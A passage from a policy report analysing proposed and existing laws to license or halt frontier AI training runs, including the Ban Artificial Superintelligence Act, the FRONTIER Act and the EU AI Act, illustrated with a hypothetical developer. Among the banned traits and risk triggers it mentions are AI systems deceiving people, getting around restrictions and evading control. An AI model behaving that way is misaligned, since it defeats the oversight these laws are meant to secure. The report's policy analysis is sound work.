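The bill would first impose an immediate moratorium on advanced AI development, lasting until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure that ControlAI chose.

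The 10²⁵ figure may be only a starting point. The News International, in *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*, reports that the department's secretary would have exclusive authority to set and update the criteria for "advanced" AI through a rolling threshold. The two accounts are consistent if Congress sets the initial number and the secretary can later change it. This would help with the common criticism that fixed compute thresholds go out of date. It would also let one official decide, without a vote in Congress, whether a company's next run needs permission.

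A pause that lasts until a department is fully staffed could be long. The most recent cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over agencies that already had staff and rules. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many specialists from the companies it regulates, or compete with those companies for them. The Senate would also have to confirm the president's nominee for secretary, so a dispute between them could prolong the pause even if neither intended it. As with the pauses in pathogen research, the end date would depend on when officials finished their work.

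Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department would write rules for AI development, with scientific and technical advice from a new board. The rules would have to require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would therefore set most of the standard for approval, and nobody can yet say what evidence it would accept.

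Accounts conflict on when a company would need permission. An Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes federal approval before deployment. The News International describes federal permission before training. According to Stan, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI.

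These descriptions can be read as compatible. A charter to build advanced AI would license the developer, while the approval that the Associated Press describes would apply to a particular finished model. On this reading, a company would need a licence before training, but not separate permission for each run.

It is unclear whether the department could reject a plan or would simply receive it. The word "final" in Roll Call's account weakly suggests an earlier approval. The News International's claim that training needs permission deserves less weight than the other reports because it comes from a short second-hand article that gets the bill's name slightly wrong. The department's power to reject plans may also depend on rules it has yet to write.

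Suppose the pause is over and Halden has its charter. If the bill only requires Halden to file its plan, the company can start training on 15 March as it intended, with its checkpoints on an exposed network and no test for hacking ability until the end. If the department has to approve the plan, Halden can't start training until it has fixed both faults. The bill would create a training licence only if it required this approval.

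The bill would also ban superintelligence and its precursors outright, regardless of the compute used. The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence in the weeks before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September announcement, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Under the later wording, equaling people at most work would no longer be enough by itself for a model to count as superintelligence.

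Such a model could still fall under a broader prohibition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes the bill's category of "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including deploying it inside a company.

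Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the announcement in which the sponsors claimed that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. People could disagree about whether a doubling is a great acceleration.

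The sponsors' announcement is political writing, and a court would not have to treat it as a definition. The court might decide that a model "automates" research only when it does the whole job without people. Even so, Reason has found a real problem. Because the ban covers possession, a company unsure about its current model would risk prosecution by keeping the weights while it waited for an answer.

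The ban could also stop some training runs before they start, even if the department had no power to refuse a plan. Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. If a developer's forecasts before a large run suggested that the new model would be able to automate AI research, executives who went ahead could face prosecution if the model turned out to have that ability. The company's lawyers might stop runs that no official had reviewed. They might also discourage engineers from making forecasts, since a written prediction of a banned ability would be good evidence of recklessness.

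**Monitoring.** The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. During training, officials would need to see checkpoints and test results, and probably inspect the computers on which the developer stores and runs its models. The sponsors' one-page summary gives no details about that access. The access matters because a department that relied on the developer's own reports would have trouble finding a dangerous capability that the developer had missed or hidden.

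Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could also lose the right to work in the industry for a decade, according to The News International. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that would dissolve the company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business.

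Such penalties could deter a company that would treat a fine as a cost of doing business. They are less useful against ordinary faults like Halden's missing test, because officials would be reluctant to dissolve a large company over a mistake it could fix in a week. Withholding approval until the company fixes the fault would probably work better in those cases.

### Who supports the bill and who opposes it

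Some of the bill's support comes from inside the AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, endorsed it in a statement the Los Angeles Times carried. So did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer and considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. These endorsements don't show how many of their colleagues agree, or whether the two prefer this bill to a narrower one.

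In Congress, the bill's support comes mainly from the left of the Democratic Party. The News International names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a backer. After the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for her party's top priorities on the first day of the new Congress to be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence.

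The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger safeguards, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The group's position may be more worrying for the sponsors than criticism from opponents of regulation, because the sponsors will need votes from people who share their concern but disagree with their remedy.

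Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favours lighter technology regulation, opposed any ban on advances in AI. He argued in the foundation's statement, ITIF (2026), that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The foundation was responding to the announcement of 3 September, nearly three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, so it was objecting to the idea of a ban and not to the details of the review. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. How much medical progress the bill would prevent depends on whether useful medical systems need more than 10²⁵ FLOP or have one of the forbidden traits.

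Conservative critics worry more about who would hold the power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but objects to a cabinet agency that would decide which systems may proceed, and warns that it could become politicised. The article also cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak as reasons to doubt the government's competence, while conceding that they don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Those losses are weak evidence either way. The concern about politicisation is stronger, because a secretary who serves at the president's pleasure would both set the threshold and issue the charters.

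President Trump has resisted calls for binding oversight and describes AI development as a race the United States must win. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for either.

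### What the midterm elections changed

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Republicans controlled both chambers and the bill had almost no chance of passing. In November 2026 Democrats won both. Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* reported that they would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats. The law firm Akin, in *A Political Shakeup* (2026), counted 237 Democratic seats in the House, with 51 races still uncalled.

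Those majorities will let Democrats choose which bills come up, but Democrats won't be able to enact them alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need six Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and 13 to override a veto. Even if they had won every House race still uncalled in Akin's count, they would have had 288 seats, two short of an override. Trump has said he doesn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", but he has also threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda.

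Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported after the elections that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. That would at least give them a chance to tighten the definitions.

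The Democrats are also divided over what to pass. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to a federal charter for AI companies like the one for banks. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, favours enforceable standards, mandatory incident reports and independent audits before release. Those audits would come after the training run, at a different stage of a model's development than the one Sanders and Casar start from.

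National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents before any major law. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Congress is also much less likely to override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for some harms their systems cause. The need for 60 Senate votes favours bipartisan proposals such as the FRONTIER Act. Supporters might also attach AI provisions to a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto, but a short reporting provision would be much easier to attach than a new cabinet department.

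Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Reason reports that in an interview released on 11 November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and thought it might win some Republican support. Such a bill could drop the new department and the general pause, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses once and leaves undefined. Developers already use AI in much of their AI research, so the drafters would have to decide how much of that research AI may do before a training run becomes illegal.

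The election results are also weak evidence that voters want a pause. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed, and notes that voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Those votes could help politicians who want to regulate where data centres go, but we can infer little from them about whether people want training runs to require government approval.

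### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | What the developer files | Who decides, and the test | When a covered run may start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Possible dangerous capabilities, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example | Evidence of security and risk management | A government licensing body, using safety standards | Once the company has a development licence |
| *Certified Safe* | Only the largest projects | A plan and evidence of safety | An approval regulator, relying on experiments where possible | After approval of the run |
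| Center for AI Policy | High-concern tier, at first largely by compute | A permit application with planned precautions | A new federal agency, asking whether the precautions prevent major security risks | After the agency grants a permit (medium-concern runs can start after registration) |
| ControlAI | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A description of the model and its predicted capabilities | A national regulator, using a list of forbidden results | After the regulator grants a training licence |
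| Belfield | A compute threshold | Notice at first, later a risk assessment or safety case | National regulators, eventually asking whether the risks are low enough | Without waiting at first, and only after approval in the last phase |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, which the secretary could apparently change | A pre-development plan, and probably an application for a charter | A new federal department, using rules it has yet to write and a ban on six traits | Not during the pause, and afterwards with a charter and possibly approval of the plan |

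## Laws and bills that require notice or allow a stop

Several laws already require developers to report a large training run or plan for its dangers, though they don't require anyone's permission for the run. Some pending bills would add a power to halt one. The main question for each law or bill is whether an official who spotted the faults in Halden's plan could act on them before the model was finished.

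### Two early American attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the size and date of a training run, how they protected the training process from theft and tampering, who held the weights, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry.

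In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put these reports on a schedule. Each quarter, a company would have reported any covered training that was under way or planned for the next six months, and it would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Halden's run, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been too small to be covered. If Halden had doubled it to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken about sixteen weeks on the same chips, officials could have asked about its checkpoints and learnt of the exposed network, but they could not have made Halden move the checkpoints. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

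California's SB 1047 came closer to setting conditions on training. Its first version, from February 2024, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, certain hazardous capabilities. A developer that couldn't rule this out could still train the model, but first had to take precautions, such as protecting it from theft and being able to shut it down. The developer made the determination itself, so the bill would have required a risk assessment with consequences, rather than a licence.

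The legislature had dropped the determination by the time it passed the bill in August 2024. The final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included halting the training run itself. The state's attorney general could have sued over a breach, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The shutdown requirement was still relevant to stop orders, which are of little use if the developer cannot obey them quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

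### The European Union's notice duty

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty now in force to report a training run before it finishes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually know before training starts because they reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission, in its July 2025 guidelines, expects them to estimate total training compute before a large pre-training run.

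Halden's original run is above the threshold. If Halden plans to sell the model in Europe and makes its estimate on 1 March, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, the day it wants to start. It does not have to wait for a reply before starting. It can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission's answer affects only which duties apply.

Those duties apply during training. The developer must assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as its use, and must protect the model against theft. The guidelines treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life cycle. Halden's exposed checkpoints could therefore breach the Act before training ended.

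The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its strongest measure is to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to have the developer withdraw or recall it. It has no express power to stop a training run. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the extent of the Commission's powers during a run is open to dispute. Its influence over Halden would come mostly from the prospect of lost European sales, which a company with no plans to sell there could ignore.

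### State laws

California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Skipping a test for hacking ability halfway through training could lead to a fine if Halden's framework promised the test, but the state would have a much weaker case otherwise.

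New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The office can't halt a training run, and the ban would not have halted one either, since it applied to release.

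California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, not yet law, that include baseline safety standards and would allow emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The article's main concern is that the shutdown power depends on someone being able to recognise an imminent catastrophe, when nobody has settled what evidence would be enough.

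### Export controls and voluntary testing

Congress has not passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 the federal government used export law for much the same purpose. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says Washington forced the company to suspend the models, which were its most advanced.

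Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled goods, software or technology leave the country. Its rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. This makes a service with users around the world fairly easy to interrupt. Training is harder to interrupt because a company can train a model in the United States without exporting anything. Officials might slow a run by requiring licences for the foreign engineers who work on it, but that would be an indirect way to deal with an unsafe plan. The June restrictions affected access to models that Anthropic had already built, so they are a weak precedent for stopping a run.

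The government can also refuse to buy from a developer, which may hurt the developer but doesn't stop it from training. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

Ten days before the suspension, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that took a much lighter approach. It told agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials therefore see the models when they are close to release. The order states that this process does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration used another law to take two models out of service.

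### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, contains the most detailed stop power now before Congress. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan were among those who introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size. The lowest tier covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

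The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Press reports differ on whether the government could use the bill against training, and The News International mentions only a power to halt deployment. The power to suspend or restrict was added after the June draft that preceded the bill. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which covers that draft, lists fines and injunctions among the remedies but not this power.

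**What counts as a frontier model.** The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On a literal reading, Halden's doubled run would not involve a frontier model until it had used five-sixths of its compute, more than thirteen weeks in. The drafters evidently had unfinished runs in mind, because their definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun to train such a model. A court might well read the bill to cover unfinished runs, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words about planned compute.

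**Imminent catastrophic risk.** The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to be close at hand, but the harm itself could be months away. A Secretary who wanted to act early would rely on that reading. The developer would reply that it makes the word "imminent" redundant, since any real risk is in some sense present.

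Neither reading would help much with Halden. On 25 March the doubled run would be ten days old and would have used about 9% of its compute. The Secretary would have to find that this weak, partly trained model already posed a risk of mass casualties. The two faults make a later disaster more likely, but they would hardly support that finding by themselves.

If the Secretary did have grounds, the order could come quickly because it would begin as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and takes effect when the department serves it. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. After the order, the developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence for the order.

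A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapsed. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time based on current facts. Orders would also normally cover later models that learned in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by moving its work to a successor. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

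Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A single department could therefore halt a developer's training for six weeks, and its Secretary would also decide the outcome of the hearing. This is a substantial power, though the FDA can put a clinical trial on hold in a similar way.

The bill would also make the new procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this clause would have prevented the June suspension depends on why the government acted. If officials acted because foreigners might obtain the technology, they could say that the clause did not apply.

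As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It defines auditing to include catastrophic-risk requirements to obtain "approval as a condition of" developing or training a model. The bill would therefore probably stop California or New York from creating its own training licence.

### Between a recommendation and an emergency

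One provision of the FRONTIER Act resembles a developer licence because it would bar large developers from developing a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and officials could not reject it on the grounds that a training plan was dangerous. The penalty for having no statement is $10,000 a day, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large run.

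Under the bill, ordinary safety checks would be done by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The organisation would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report to the department at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

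If Halden were big enough to need a verifier, the verifier could find the exposed network and the missing test and recommend that Halden fix both. Halden would have 14 days to reply, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the reply was good enough. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the reports, but not for declining to follow its advice, so Halden could do all three and still train with both faults.

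Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close known gaps early, not only once a catastrophe is imminent. A power to order a specific repair would help most in Halden's case. The official would need less evidence than for a stop order, because they would only have to show that the precaution was missing.

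### Bills that act at release

Other bills would require a review only after a model is finished. Mitt Romney and four Senate colleagues from both parties introduced one in the U.S., the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It would have given a new Commerce Department office up to 90 days to review a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its release. The office could have forbidden deployment if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

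Under S. 5616, the office would have set binding standards for adversarial testing and other safeguards during data preparation and training. A company that ignored them could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could also have asked a court for "appropriate relief", and a judge might conceivably have halted a run that broke the standards. The office itself could have blocked a model's release but not its training.

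Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a similar approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model. The department might learn a lot about how a developer trains its models, but its sanction would apply only when a model was ready for customers.

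The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the reviewer. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This standstill period would resemble the one for drug trials, but it would begin after training.

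### Rival stop powers

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft uses thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA, it differs from that act in two large ways. It covers only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. It also would not let the Commerce Department suspend a model without asking a federal judge in Washington to order it.

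Involving a judge would protect developers from a hasty or poorly justified order. It would also delay action in an emergency, because the government would have to persuade a court first, as it does in merger cases.

It is less clear how the draft treats training. CNA describes a power to block a model's "release or use", but the clause that restrains other agencies also covers development. If both descriptions are accurate, the draft would bar most agencies from suspending training without clearly giving anyone the power to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), noted that no incident the leading laboratories had recently reported came near the draft's thresholds. The federal government therefore could not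 have used the draft's powers after those incidents unless it could show that something far worse was imminent.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have required. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests. The July attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. A covered system must also have earned at least $500 million the year before, so a model still in training, which has earned nothing, would not qualify.

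Groups outside Congress also want a stop power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, included an emergency authority in its blueprint for federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, called for authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

| Bill | Ground for a stop | Who decides | Can it halt training? |
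|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, though the wording is unclear for a run still below 10²⁶ operations |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, from three causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Apparently not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | Apparently not |
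| S. 5616 (lapsed) | Weapons or cyber risks that the developer has not reduced enough | An under secretary of Commerce | Not directly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Refusal to take part in testing | Set by the statute | No |
| American AI Security Act | Failure to follow the NSA's recommendations | The NSA, under Commerce rules | No |

### Where the bills are heading

In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Trahan has been reworking the bill since the midterm elections, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state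 could presumably require a licence for training. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the text a week later.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a separate bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy's statement mentions companies doing their homework before systems are widely used, which suggests a focus on deployment, but the sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

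Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his company's draft on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his outline for legislation would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The outline also raises the possibility of a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. The government could block models it judged unsafe after independent testing, but the outline as reported doesn't let officials reject the risk assessment and refuse the training run. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

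Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the proposed waits were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Bullock agreed with much of the outline but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it, because the only federal bill the company had promoted was the October draft. He proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei described, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

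## Which training runs are covered, and how unreported ones could be found

If a rule makes developers wait before training, they need to know in advance which runs it covers. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a measure that developers already know when they plan a run, and most have chosen training compute.

### Why compute is the usual test

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) explains why compute is attractive to lawmakers. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and training a large model requires a lot of it. A developer can estimate the total in advance, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because large amounts cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also avoids burdening universities and small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise calls compute the most suitable measure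 at present for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent opinions. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critique by the AI developer Cohere, grants that outsiders can verify compute and that developers often know it early.

None of them claims that compute measures danger. Pistillo and colleagues want officials to use a threshold as a filter for deciding which runs to examine more closely. A rough filter does little harm if developers only have to fill in a form, but under a training licence every harmless run it catches has to wait for approval.

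The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose models give two methods of estimating the total. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieves. The architecture method starts from the model's design, as the 6ND formula does. For Halden's plan, both methods give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An official with both sets of figures can compare them. If Halden has reserved enough chips for twice the planned work, the official has good reason to ask what the rest are for.

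### What counts towards the total

Suppose Halden follows its 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training with another 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. If the law counts only pre-training, Halden is 40% below the threshold.

Whether the run is covered could also depend on whether the law counts the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, generating attempts takes a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, and learning from them takes the rest. If the law counted only the learning, the total would be 9.75 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The EU would probably count both, because its guidelines include generating synthetic data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

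In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) prefer not to rely on compute, and they raise more questions about how to count it. If a run fails and restarts from a checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? Does work on an experimental technique count if it brought no improvement? They accept that lawmakers could answer these questions, but they expect answers to vary by state and companies to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

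The answers matter more now because post-training appears to take a larger share of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that the share used to be roughly 1%, and they report 2025 estimates of 10 to 20%. Halden plans for 45%, on the assumption that the share has kept growing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training.

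Halden's training compute would pass 10²⁶ FLOP only after four-fifths of its reinforcement learning was done. A review before training therefore has to rely on the planned total, which may change once engineers see how the base model turns out. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. A law could address later changes by holding each developer to the total it declared. Halden could then complete a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence, but would need one before extending it past 10²⁶.

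### Hard cases for a threshold

**A run in several parts.** Halden could train a model almost to the threshold, save it, and describe the rest of the training as a new run. The law can address this by counting all the compute that went into the final parameters, whoever paid for it and whenever it was used. Officials would then need to know whether a "new" model secretly began as an old one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that developers start every new model from random parameters produced by a known formula, so that an inspector can reproduce the starting point.

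**Further training of an old model.** The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Halden's model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than half the compute used in Halden's pre-training. If the company can't find out the original figure, it can use a third of the legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

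Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that institutions have used modest data and far less than a third of an open model's original training compute to change its capabilities quickly and materially. The one-third rule may be reasonable for deciding who has to write documentation, but it would be a weak test for deciding who needs permission to train, especially if the original model came from abroad and no regulator had reviewed it.

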